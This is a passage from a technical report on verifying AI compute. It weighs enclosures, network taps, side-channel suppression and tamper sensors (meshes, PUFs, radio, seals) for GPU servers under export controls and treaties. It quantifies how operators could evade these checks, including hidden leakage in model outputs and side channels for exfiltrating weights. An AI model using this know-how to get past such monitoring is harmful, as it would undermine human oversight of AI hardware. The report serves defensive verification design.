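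As of early December 2026, the act was close to passing but not yet law. The Senate had already included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed it and related bills. Eastland's unnamed sources said he was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the final package. Both chambers still had to vote on that package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

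An enclosure might satisfy the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, "a physical security mechanism", or periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. That wording favours Fleet Intelligence, which already exists, over an enclosure that is still under development. The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes in the negotiations.

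Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random or come at short notice, so an operator could hide hardware before the inspectors arrive. This is a good objection, because sampling works only if the operator can neither predict which GPUs the inspectors will pick nor move them in time.

The act is aimed at smuggling and would help establish where exported GPUs are. It does not cover GPUs in American data centers, and knowing which country a GPU is in does not show whether its operator has opened it. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued separate rules meant to keep restricted customers from using American technology remotely through data centers in third countries. Martin writes that the rules require a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

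### What is left for an enclosure

The existing features are strong as long as nobody has physical access to the hardware they rely on. The table lists what each feature proves and what an enclosure would have to guarantee for that proof to hold against an operator who does have physical access.

| Feature | What it proves | What it assumes about physical access | Gap for an enclosure to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
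| Secure boot (Hopper and later) | The GPU is running firmware that Nvidia signed | Nobody has altered the circuits that check the signature | Reveal or respond to attempts to reach the die |
| Device key and attestation (Hopper and later) | Which GPU is answering, with which firmware and settings | The key has never left the GPU | Protect the key, and keep the guarantee processor and GPU together |
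| Encrypted channel to the CPU (Hopper and later) | Nobody between the CPU and GPU can read the data or change it unnoticed | Nobody has broken into the CPU or the GPU | Protect both ends, which means enclosing the CPU too |
| NVLink in Protected PCIe mode (Hopper) | Attestation covers the GPUs and switches, but the data between them is readable | Nobody taps the links | Surround the GPUs, switches and links |
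| Encrypted NVLink (Blackwell, Rubin) | Nobody can read the data between GPUs on the way | Nobody has opened the GPUs | Protect each GPU and its memory |
| Location check with attestation (Blackwell, Rubin) | The GPU's key is within a certain distance of a trusted server | The key is still in the GPU, and the GPU is intact | Show that nobody has separated the key from the GPU or altered the GPU on site |

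## Choosing what to enclose: chip, board, server, rack or building

Different gaps in Nvidia's own protection require different enclosures, from one around a single GPU to one around a whole Hopper server. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, an accelerator board, the accelerators in a tray, a rack, or something larger. A guarded building is also an enclosure, and if it is secure enough, the smaller ones are unnecessary.

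### Five boundaries for 10,000 GPUs

The smallest enclosure would cover only the chip package, which contains the die and its HBM. It gives an attacker the least surface but leaves all links outside the package exposed, so the chip should encrypt whatever it sends. Petrie and Aarne add that a larger enclosure may still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip's surface. Enclosing a finished package would require work between the die and its heat sink, so this option mainly suits future accelerators that Nvidia designs for it.

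A board enclosure surrounds one accelerator, including its power converters. A server enclosure surrounds all eight GPUs of an HGX H100, the assembly inside the DGX H100 and similar servers from other manufacturers. A rack enclosure surrounds an NVL72. The table compares these options for an operator with 10,000 GPUs.

| Boundary | What stays exposed | Enclosures | GPUs lost if one wall fails | Total wall area | Time to deploy |
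|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The board and every link | 10,000 | 1 | 80 m² | 3.7–7.9 years, with a redesign |
| Board | NVLink, PCIe, switches and CPUs | 10,000 | 1 | 800 m² | 1–3 years |
| Server (HGX H100) | The network between servers | 1,250 | 8 | 2,300 m² | 1–3 years |
| Rack (NVL72) | The network between racks | 139 | 72 | 1,300 m² | 1–3 years |
| Building | Whatever leaves the site | 1 | 10,000 | The building's shell | Weeks or months, as a target |

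The areas are rough and assume a package 6 centimetres square, a board enclosure of 20 by 12 by 5 centimetres, a server of 48 by 36 by 90 centimetres and a rack of 0.6 by 1.2 by 2.2 metres. Servers need the most wall area because fans, CPUs and air take up much of the space inside them. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to three years is for tamper-evident enclosures in general, and an enclosure that disables the GPUs would probably take longer. The target for the building comes from Cankaya, who wants a system that uses existing parts.

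Standard dimensions also limit the choice. GPU boards sit close together under large heat sinks, which leaves little room for a wall around each board. Servers slide into racks of a standard width, so a builder would have to either line the existing case or make the server taller, and fewer of the taller servers would fit in each rack. A wall around the whole rack takes up floor space instead.

A larger enclosure gives an attacker more GPUs for each wall opened. Suppose again that opening any enclosure without leaving a trace costs $50,000. The attacker then spends $50,000 per GPU for a board with one GPU, $6,250 for a server with 8 and about $700 for a rack with 72. The attacker still has to alter each GPU, but a rack wall must be much harder to open than a board wall to give the same protection. The operator can also spend more on a rack wall. If $300 to $600 of added hardware per GPU is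 acceptable, the budget for each rack is $21,600 to $43,200, which could pay for better sensors.

The size of the enclosure also affects how many enclosures inspectors must check at random. Suppose the operator has altered 200 of its 10,000 GPUs, opening as few enclosures as possible. If inspectors never overlook an alteration, they need to check 148 of the 10,000 board enclosures for a 95 percent chance of finding an altered GPU. With servers they need to check 140 of 1,250. With racks they need to check 88 of 139, which is so many that they may as well inspect them all.

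### What crosses each wall

Whether an enclosure around a server contains all the NVLink traffic depends on the machine. In an HGX H100 server, NVLink connects the eight GPUs through switches inside the case. In an NVL72, the GPUs and switches are in separate trays, so NVLink traffic leaves every server but stays inside the rack.

| Boundary | HGX H100 | NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | NVLink, PCIe, power, up to 700 watts of heat | NVLink, links to the CPU and network, power, up to 1,200 watts of heat |
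| Board | NVLink, PCIe, power, heat from one GPU | NVLink, network and storage links, power, coolant for two GPUs and a CPU |
| Server or tray | Network, storage and management cables, power, air to cool eight GPUs | NVLink to the switches, network and management cables, power, coolant for four GPUs and two CPUs |
| Rack | The same connections for each server in the rack | Network and management cables, about eight power cables, coolant and some air for 72 GPUs |
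| Building | Outside network cables, grid power, cooling, staff and spare parts | The same |

The best place for the enclosure is therefore around the server for an HGX H100 and around the rack for an NVL72, because this keeps the fastest links inside. Petrie and Aarne put a modern network card's capacity at up to 100 gigabytes per second, a ninth of what NVLink carries for one H100. A bigger enclosure has more heat to remove. The GPUs alone give off up to 5.6 kilowatts in an HGX server and about 86 kilowatts in an NVL72.

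### Pods and shipping containers

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) adds two sizes between a rack and a building. One is the pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that train or run a model together. Enclosing a pod is useful because the operator can make claims about a complete job, such as a training step or an answer to a user, while the heaviest traffic stays inside. A gateway machine would record what enters and leaves. A gap of a few feet around each pod would make it harder for nearby equipment to pick up stray signals. When a chip fails, though, the verifier may have to send an inspector to watch the repair.

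A shipping container could hold one or more pods for a military that will not reveal where its computers are. Both sides would check the hardware at a shared facility, and the owner could then take the sealed container anywhere. The container would stay in contact with the verifier, and if contact was lost for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. Data from the tamper sensors might reveal the container's location, and the owner would have to leave broken GPUs in place or return the container to the facility for repairs.

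Sealing hardware in any of these enclosures does not establish that it was sound beforehand. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check a leading chip, which has tens of billions of transistors, without destroying it. They prefer to record traffic at the boundary, using simpler equipment that both sides can inspect. If there are recorders at the boundaries of both the pod and the building, an operator who gets data past one set still has to get it past the other.

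### Guarding the building and recording its traffic

Cankaya's design makes the building the main enclosure because Cankaya doubts that tamper protection will soon, if ever, be fully reliable against a highly capable state. Cankaya bases this doubt on research and conversations with security experts, and invites specialists to correct it. If Cankaya is right, no enclosure can replace guards in a treaty between major powers, though seals and PUFs would still help as a supporting layer.

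Guards, cameras and sensors would constantly monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch, the cables of the verifier's equipment and the outside perimeter. Other sensors would detect suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would check random samples of the monitoring equipment and of any seals.

These measures protect the hardware but do not show what it computes. To learn that, the verifier would install network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable. The tap calculates a hash of the traffic when a user's question reaches the GPUs and the answer goes back. A hash is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the data. The verifier receives only the hash, and the operator keeps the data.

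Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into a small, isolated group of computers inside the data center. The operator, the verifier and a third party each trust one of these computers. Each computer repeats the work to check whether the declared model produces the recorded answer, then checks whether the job was allowed. No result leaves the group until their results match. An operator who cannot supply data that matches a hash fails the check.

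This arrangement spares two rival states from having to trust the same processor. According to Cankaya, arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The parts that both sides must trust here are even simpler. One is a splitter, in which two glass fibres touch so that light passes into both. An inspector can check it with a microscope.

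For models that answer users, the taps could go around pods of a few hundred accelerators, because little data has to leave a pod. Training is harder because the GPUs exchange so much data that the verifier would need either taps on very fast links or a boundary as large as the whole training cluster.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a version for the whole data center in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their gateway sits on every connection to the outside world. It hashes the contents of each packet and uses random numbers, generated jointly by both parties, to overwrite the parts of the header where an operator could hide a message. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

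An operator could still hide some data in the model's answers. Tiny rounding differences can change the result when the verifier's computers repeat a calculation, so the verifier has to tolerate small deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Repeating the calculation exactly would prevent most of this leakage, and they cite evidence that this is possible if the operator records details such as the software version and how many requests the GPUs processed together.

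The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers at that speed, so that part of the gateway looks feasible. More basically, a tap at the edge of the building only makes it harder to get the results of a forbidden computation out, and does not prevent the computation itself.

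Harack and colleagues describe a stricter gateway that uses two keys, one from each party, to encrypt everything leaving the building. A state could then train a model there but not use it elsewhere until the verifier agreed to decrypt it.

### Cheap walls against leaking signals

Taps are of little use if the operator can get data out another way. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (MIRI, 2026), a survey Cankaya wrote after three weeks of research, lists possible routes including radio, hidden optical fibres, power cables, and sound travelling through air, metal or cooling water. A building's walls do not block all of them. In one experiment the survey cites, researchers sent 100,000 bits per second through 15 centimetres of concrete using radio waves from ordinary memory chips.

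MIRI's survey does not try to stop every leak. It aims to keep them below a few thousand bits per second, and uses the Shannon–Hartley theorem to work out what that takes:

*C* = *B* · log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*C* is the most data a channel can carry, in bits per second. *B* is the width of its frequency band, in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the signal's power divided by the noise's. To limit a band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the defender has to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. A metal wall weakens the signal, and a jammer adds noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold, but they don't have to let in the air, power and fibres that a group of AI racks needs.

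The example design encloses eight NVL72 racks, or 576 GPUs, in sheet metal. Cables, pipes and air enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends. The verifier controls the jammers, so its receivers can subtract their noise and detect any signal underneath. Filters on the power cables block most electrical signals. The cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank, because sound and electricity would travel along an unbroken column of water. A glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills up from below.

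This enclosure limits secret communication between the hardware and its owner, a different job from the tamper-responsive enclosures in the flexHEG proposal. Anyone who gets through its doors can reach the GPUs, so guards have to protect both the wall and what is inside.

The survey estimates the parts at $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the hardware, or $60 to $260 per GPU. Power filters account for much of the uncertainty because manufacturers currently build them mostly to order and by hand. The estimate assumes mass production for AI clusters around the world.

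Guards and inspections would cost much more than the parts. The most thorough inspection takes racks apart, possibly destroying them, to look for hidden devices. Inspecting ten racks this way could destroy $40 million of hardware, or 7 percent of the value of a 139-rack cluster. If a tenth of all racks contained a hidden device and inspectors always recognised one, inspecting ten racks would give a 65 percent chance of finding at least one device. A verifier could spread these inspections over many clusters or destroy only the cheaper suspicious parts. Even so, the figure of less than 1 percent covers only a small part of the system's cost.

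Whether a leak of a few thousand bits per second is acceptable depends on what the operator wants to smuggle out. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But the same leak could send a page of text in about five seconds, so a few people could secretly read the answers of a forbidden model running inside the enclosure.

MIRI's survey suggests regular memory wipes as a further defence. The verifier would erase any hidden model by filling all the GPUs' memory with random data, which takes tens of minutes for a pod. Reloading the model through a slow leak would take years. But the operator could keep a copy on an undeclared drive, which inspectors might find. The operator could also try to bring the model back through the monitored cables, since Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden data in incoming traffic.

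The monitored cable may leak more than the walls. If each GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second, as in the gateway estimate, and each token leaks 0.1 bits, 576 GPUs could leak about 115,000 bits per second in their answers. Verifiers will therefore gain little from spending more on the walls until they can repeat the GPUs' calculations exactly.

### What guards cannot protect

The forum comment *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs* argues for guarded sites because noticing a break-in is much easier than preventing one. If someone is sure to notice, the enclosure only has to slow the intruder down, so it can have doors for repairs, and its designers don't have to find every flaw in advance. The comment assumes that thieves would need months to put stolen GPUs to use and that somebody would respond forcefully in the meantime.

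This works for a site that the verifier controls or shares with other parties, but not if each state keeps its GPUs on its own territory. A government that expelled the foreign guards would have a complete, working data center the same day. Harack and colleagues point out that a state that leaves an agreement may be able to seize whatever is within its borders. The other side would know at once, but only enclosures that disable the GPUs automatically would stop the state from using them.

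Guards also need access day and night for as long as the agreement lasts. A government may not want foreign staff near its most sensitive computers, and guards can take bribes or pass on secrets. Cankaya suggests teams of guards from different backgrounds who watch one another, which makes corruption harder but puts more people on site.

Guards in a data center also can't protect GPUs that are somewhere else. Operators buy, move, repair and sell GPUs, and someone could alter one at any of these stages. A sealed enclosure can travel with the GPU, so the next inspector can tell whether anyone has opened it. Guards would have to accompany every shipment to offer the same assurance.

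### Which boundary suits which situation

A cloud customer who doesn't trust the cloud company's guards needs a tamper-responsive enclosure that contains the CPUs and the links between GPUs. The enclosure therefore has to surround the whole server in the case of an HGX H100, or the whole rack in the case of an NVL72.

A domestic regulator can legally send inspectors into a data center, so tamper-evident enclosures of the same sizes would probably be enough. They would also avoid the expense of permanent guards.

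Between rival states, guarded buildings with taps around each pod look like the fastest option, provided both governments accept foreign staff and neither expects the other to withdraw suddenly. If sudden withdrawal is a serious risk, the GPUs also need server or rack enclosures that can disable them. Sealed containers are worth considering only where a government refuses to reveal where its hardware is.

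Board enclosures make most sense for GPUs that encrypt all their links, and for operators who often replace or resell single accelerators.

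## Detecting an attempt to open the enclosure

A strong wall delays intruders but doesn't detect them. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) cites a 1973 lecture by David Boak of the US National Security Agency, who said that even the best safes withstand an expert for only several minutes. Makers of cryptographic hardware therefore rely on sensors, and their products are the predecessors of the GPU enclosure.

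The IBM 4758, a secure coprocessor from around the turn of the century, was a small computer on an expansion card. It stored cryptographic keys and did the calculations that needed them, so the keys never had to leave the card. A flexible foil with fine conductive tracks enclosed the card's core. The device checked these tracks for breaks, short circuits and changes in conductivity, while other sensors monitored temperature and radiation. Götte and Scheuermann write that the industry's construction methods have hardly changed since.

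The foil did not have to let much heat out, because the card used an ordinary PCI slot, which supplies at most 25 watts. A single H100 gives off up to 700 watts, and the eight GPUs in an HGX server give off up to 5,600 watts.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes a successor, the IBM 4765. Its foil has four layers of tracks surrounded by opaque resin. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are at most 300 micrometres apart. A battery has to power the monitoring circuit from the factory onwards, even during shipping, and the keys are lost if it runs out. Heat and vibration in transit can cause false alarms, so such devices usually travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating temperature of only 10 to 35 °C. The air leaving a GPU server is often hotter than that, so the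 server would be a harsh environment for this foil.

### Conductive meshes

The tracks on such a foil form a mesh. The simplest way to monitor it is to pass a small current through each track and measure the resistance. The current stops if a drill cuts the track, and the resistance drops if a tool connects two tracks. Finer meshes detect smaller holes. With tracks and gaps 100 micrometres wide, any hole 300 micrometres across will damage at least one track.

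A complete break in the mesh changes its resistance so much that the designer can set the alarm threshold far from the normal value. Partial damage is harder to distinguish from a change in temperature. The resistance of copper rises by about 0.4 percent per degree Celsius, so warming a copper mesh by 40 °C raises its resistance by about 16 percent. If the threshold allows for that much warming, the monitor will miss any damage that changes the resistance by less.

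Another method is to measure capacitance, the ability of two tracks to store charge between them. Capacitance depends on how much the tracks overlap and how far apart they are. The monitor sends a signal through one track and measures how much of it reaches a second track that crosses the first. A hole removes some of the overlap, which weakens the signal. Capacitance also changes when an object comes close to the tracks, whereas resistance changes only if something happens to the tracks themselves.

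The newest method uses echoes. Götte and Scheuermann (2026) built a device that, as the electronics site Hackaday explains, sends a sharp electrical pulse into the mesh and times the echoes that come back. An undamaged mesh has a characteristic pattern of echoes, and damage adds another. The delay *t* of the new echo also shows how far along the track the damage is:

*d* = *v*·*t*/2

Here *v* is the speed of the pulse, about 15 centimetres per nanosecond on a typical circuit board. An echo that arrives after two nanoseconds therefore comes from 15 centimetres away.

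The device detected every intrusion in tests of several advanced kinds, including touching the mesh with a measuring probe and soldering to it. In a GPU server, where the mesh would keep warming up and vibrating, the false-alarm rate would matter just as much as the detection rate.

All three methods need continuous power to detect an intrusion as it happens. In the IBM cards, the battery supplies this power whenever the host computer is off.

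### Enclosures that produce their own key

Immler and colleagues designed a cover that doesn't need a battery. The cover is a physically unclonable function (PUF). Small manufacturing differences in its tracks give each cover a different set of capacitances, from which the device calculates a secret key. Damaging the cover changes the capacitances, so the device can't calculate the key again.

At the factory, a circuit under the cover measures the capacitances, calculates the key, encrypts the device's sensitive data with it and then discards the key. The circuit keeps only "helper data", which lets it correct small measurement errors later. Every time the device starts, the circuit checks for broken or connected tracks, repeats the measurements and reconstructs the key to decrypt the data. While the device runs, the mesh serves as an ordinary tamper sensor.

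The cover measures 140 by 140 millimetres and is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Sixteen electrodes run in each of two directions, giving 256 measuring points. Each point consists of about 1,800 tiny overlaps between tracks, and the circuit should be able to detect the loss of a single overlap. The circuit calculates 128 differences in capacitance between neighbouring points, which cancels variations that affect a whole region of the cover.

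The number of secret bits in each difference depends on how much it varies from cover to cover, compared with the smallest change the circuit can measure:

*H* = log₂(√(2π*e*) · *σ*/*Δ*)

The standard deviation *σ* is about 10.9 femtofarads (a femtofarad is a millionth of a billionth of a farad), and the resolution *Δ* is 1 femtofarad. Each difference therefore contains about 5.5 bits, and all 128 contain about 704 bits, well above the 256 bits of a strong key. The extra bits are useful because repeated measurements never match exactly, and correcting the errors uses up some of the secret bits.

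An enclosure PUF has no separate alarm threshold at start-up. Instead, the error correction determines how much the capacitances can change before the key is lost. Correcting more errors lets the device start over a wider range of temperatures but may also let it start after slight damage. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a dilemma and proposes an error-correction scheme to address it.

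Immler and colleagues designed a cover to detect holes at least 300 micrometres wide. They report that measurements of 115 covers, simulated attacks and environmental tests support the design. The 300-micrometre limit follows from the spacing of the cover's tracks, so it should also apply to a larger cover with equally fine tracks.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* recommends exploring PUFs as a way to avoid batteries, but an enclosure with a PUF would still need active sensors. Petrie and Aarne note that generating the key may take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. A GPU enclosure would therefore use the PUF to detect tampering that occurred while the power was off, and active sensors to detect it while the server was running.

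### Listening to the interior with radio

Radio can monitor the space inside an enclosure, whereas meshes and PUF covers monitor its wall. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) uses two antennas inside a metal case. One transmits, and the other measures the strength of the received signal at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 gigahertz. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so the measurements form a fingerprint of the interior, which changes if someone opens the lid, moves a cable or inserts an object.

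The system compares each measurement with a reference from a time when the case was known to be intact. If the signal strength at one frequency was *H*₀ and is now *H*, the deviation is

*d* = 1 − 2·*H*·*H*₀/(*H*² + *H*₀²)

This is zero if nothing has changed and approaches one if the two values are very different. If the signal falls to half its original strength, *d* is 0.2. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

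To test this, a robot lowered metal needles through small holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box measuring 60 by 31 by 11 centimetres, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside.

The second test used a working server measuring 45 by 76 by 9 centimetres, with its fans running. Staat and colleagues first took 300 measurements under varying load and discarded the 30 percent of frequencies that fluctuated most. Over the next ten days, the processors alternated between idling and full load in cycles of about three hours, and their temperature varied by more than 20 °C. The robot repeatedly inserted a needle one millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. With the threshold just high enough to prevent false alarms, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. When two radio chips costing less than $5 each replaced the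 laboratory instrument, the system detected it at 90 to 108 positions.

These figures are encouraging because they come from a real server under load, but they overstate how well the method works. The robot could reach 170 positions, and the detection rate of at least 97 percent covers only those in the part of the server where the antennas worked well. If all the other positions counted as misses, the rate would fall to about 67 percent, though more antennas would help. The tests also used only metal objects.

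The absence of false alarms is even weaker evidence, because Staat and colleagues chose the threshold to fit measurements they had already taken. Ten days without a false alarm in a fresh trial would still be compatible with an average of one every three or four days. A tester would need about 300 enclosure-years without a false alarm, for example from 300 servers running for a year, to show with 95 percent confidence that an enclosure averages less than one in 100 years.

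The radio system needs continuous power, so it needs a battery for outages. Staat and colleagues treat any loss of power as a possible intrusion, because nobody can be sure what happened while the system was off. A full measurement takes 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 milliseconds with the cheap chips, but the researchers did not try to speed up either one.

### Why changes in load can hide an intrusion

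Suppose a sensor reads 100 when the GPUs are idle and 110 when they are at full load. Noise changes the reading by up to 2 in either direction, and a small intrusion raises it by 5. If the system always compares the reading with 100, it must tolerate a difference of 12 to avoid false alarms at full load. An intrusion while the GPUs are idle raises the reading to 107 at most, so the system misses it.

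If the system also measures the load, it can compare the reading with the normal value for that load, 100 or 110, and allow a difference of only 2. The intrusion changes the reading by at least 3, so the system always detects it. In a real server, the load, temperature and fan speed all vary continuously, so the system would have to learn the normal reading for many combinations of the three.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a fan in a working desktop computer measuring 43 by 43 by 20.5 centimetres. A robot inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres at 250 positions. When the system used a 7-gigahertz range of frequencies, it detected the needle at every position. But regulations may not allow a device to transmit over such a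 wide range, so the researchers also tried a range of only 20 megahertz, which made the system much less sensitive.

They then added a circuit board with 64 small reflectors that change how radio waves bounce around the case. While the fan was running, software tried different reflector settings and chose the one that made the signal fluctuate least. The table gives the results for the narrow range.

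| Reflector setting | Fan | Threshold | False alarms | Insertions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Optimised | On | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 23% |

With random settings, the fan made the system either raise constant false alarms or miss three-quarters of the insertions. Optimising the reflectors solved most of this problem. The remaining false-alarm rate of 2.4 percent per measurement is still far too high, because at one measurement every 0.7 seconds it would produce a false alarm about every half minute. The threshold in the last row avoids this but misses slightly more insertions.

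The reflectors worked over a frequency range of about 1 gigahertz, so a designer can't easily combine them with the full 7 gigahertz that gave the best detection. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also placed the measuring equipment outside the computer, but a finished system would have to fit inside the enclosure.

### Rotating meshes

In Götte and Scheuermann's earlier design, a coarse mesh spins around the protected computer, which can stay still. The tracks can be much wider than in a normal mesh because an intruder would have to work on a moving target. An accelerometer on the mesh measures

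*a* = *ω*²·*r*

where *ω* is the speed of rotation and *r* the distance from the axis. If someone slows the mesh by 1 percent, the acceleration falls by about 2 percent. The alarm threshold therefore depends on how steadily the motor runs and how accurate the accelerometer is. The motor and the sensors both need continuous power.

Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype with a mesh of ordinary circuit boards and an accelerometer made for cars. They used it to test the accelerometer and to send power and data between the stationary and spinning parts. In their conference talk, they say wear and power consumption are not a problem, pointing to the fans and hard drives in PCs.

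A rotating enclosure is much better suited to a small device that guards keys than to a GPU server. A drum that could spin around the 48-by-36-centimetre front of an HGX server would be at least 60 centimetres across, too wide for a standard rack. The concept that Staat and colleagues describe rotates at more than 500 revolutions per minute. At 500 revolutions per minute, the outer edge of the drum would move at 16 metres per second and experience about 84 times the force of gravity. All the power, data and cooling would also have to enter near the axis.

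### Seals and cameras

Many of the seals that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material work on the same principle as a PUF, although they predate PUFs by decades. According to Götte and Scheuermann, the IAEA uses metal caps with random scratches and blobs of solder, and optical fibres cut in a random pattern. Researchers have also made prototype seals with glitter scattered through plastic.

An inspector records the seal's random pattern when closing the container. Later, someone examines the seal on site or in a laboratory and compares it with the record. The inspector accepts a certain amount of wear as normal, and this limit is the equivalent of an alarm threshold. A seal needs no power and is unaffected by changes in load, but it can't raise an alarm.

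Seals usually protect a door or a lid, so the walls also have to show whether anyone has gone through them. *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000) mentions white paint that "bleeds" red when someone cuts or scratches it. Such a coating would be easy to add to an existing server case. Weingart also suggests putting a tamper-evident layer over a tamper-responsive one. If an intruder needs several days to get through the outer layer, a regular inspection may find the damage before the intruder reaches the inner one.

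Electronic seals can report tampering remotely. The IAEA's EOSS seal consists of a cable and a small device that monitors the cable for tampering. A mesh foil like those in secure coprocessors protects the device. A similar seal could hold the doors of a GPU rack closed and report when someone opens them.

Petrie and Aarne think seals and round-the-clock cameras would be fairly simple to adapt to AI hardware. They note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but think it would be hard to tamper with a large fraction of a data center's accelerators unnoticed.

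Data centers usually already have cameras, which record who approached a rack and when. This is useful if an inspector later finds a damaged seal. A verifier would need its own cameras, with sealed housings and signed recordings. Cameras need continuous power, and a person or software has to monitor the footage. Staff and technicians pass the racks all day, so an alarm for every movement would be pointless. The system would have to compare each visit with the record of planned repairs.

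A seal could also be built inside the chip. *Nanoelectromechanical Systems (NEMS) for Hardware Security in Advanced Packaging* (2026) proposes building shape-memory materials into chip packages. Tampering would permanently change their structure, leaving evidence even if the power was off. Like other chip-level protection, this would mainly suit future GPUs. Many shape-memory materials react to heat, so designers would have to make sure a GPU's normal temperature changes did not trigger them.

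### Fitting the sensors to a GPU server

The walls of an HGX server have an area of about 1.9 square metres, 95 times that of Immler and colleagues' cover. At the same density, a PUF around the server would have about 24,000 measuring points instead of 256. It would also be harder to manufacture, because a single break or short circuit in the tracks can make a cover unusable. If 99 percent of the small covers had no faults, only 38 percent of sheets with 95 times the area would have none. A builder could use many small panels instead, but would have to protect the joints and connect every panel to the monitoring circuit.

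Air cooling is a bigger obstacle for meshes, because an HGX server needs large openings at the front and back that a solid mesh can't cover. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct path into the enclosure. A radio system would measure the shape of the foam along with the rest of the interior. The foam would slow the air, however, and no one appears to have tested it with a radio system on a GPU server. A liquid-cooled NVL72 needs much less air, so more of its outer surface could be solid and carry a mesh.

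Radio fits more easily into an existing case because antennas take up little space and the metal walls already keep most of the signal in. But the server that Staat and colleagues tested had two ordinary processors. The eight GPUs in an HGX server give off far more heat, and their power consumption can change many times a minute during training. A steel case 90 centimetres long grows by about 0.2 millimetres when it warms by 20 °C, which is twice the thickness of the finest needle that Staat and colleagues used. This does not make such a needle undetectable, because expansion and a needle affect different frequencies, but the tests need to be repeated on a GPU server with all its fans running and a realistic training load.

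In an NVL72, the metal trays would block much of the signal between compartments of the rack, so each of the 18 GPU trays and nine switch trays would probably need its own antennas. Two $5 radio chips per tray would cost $270 per rack, a small part of a typical budget of $21,600 or more. Antennas, batteries, secure processors and installation would cost extra.

Cables and pipes cause problems for every method. A mesh has to fit tightly around them, while a radio system may react if they move. Pumps and fans make them vibrate, so an installer would have to fix them firmly in place before recording the reference measurement. After a repair, somebody the verifier trusts would have to record a new reference. Staat and colleagues' radio system allows this, whereas a conventional mesh can't be resealed once opened.

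An operator who only needs tamper evidence could start with seals, coatings and cameras. If the enclosure has to detect an intrusion immediately, radio looks like the most promising method for air-cooled servers. In liquid-cooled racks, a mesh on the solid walls could supplement radio.

| Method | Needs continuous power | Evidence so far | Main difficulty on a GPU server | Suitability for retrofit |
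|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals, coatings and cameras | Cameras and electronic seals only | Long use in nuclear safeguards | Someone has to inspect them, and repairs break seals | High for tamper evidence; too slow for tamper response |
| Radio | Yes, with a battery | Ten days in a working server with ordinary processors | Fans, changing load and moving cables | Promising, but needs tests on GPU servers |
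| Conductive mesh | Yes, with a battery | Decades of use in small coprocessors; echo method tested in 2026 | Large area, heat and air openings | Moderate for liquid-cooled racks; low for air-cooled servers |
| Enclosure PUF | Only while the server runs | 115 covers, each 14 centimetres square | As for a mesh, and the key must survive temperature changes | Low until someone builds much larger covers |
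| Rotating mesh | Yes, for the motor and sensors | Small prototype | Size, and getting cables and cooling through the axis | Very low |
| Shape-memory material in the chip package | No | Proposal | The manufacturer has to build it in | None for existing GPUs |

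## Deciding what happens when tampering is detected

Detecting an intrusion immediately is worthwhile only if the response comes in time to stop the intruder. Petrie and Aarne would erase data and keys to stop a thief, and permanently disable the GPUs to enforce a promise about their future use. Milder responses are enough for some verifiers and do much less damage in a false alarm.

### From a log entry to a destroyed chip

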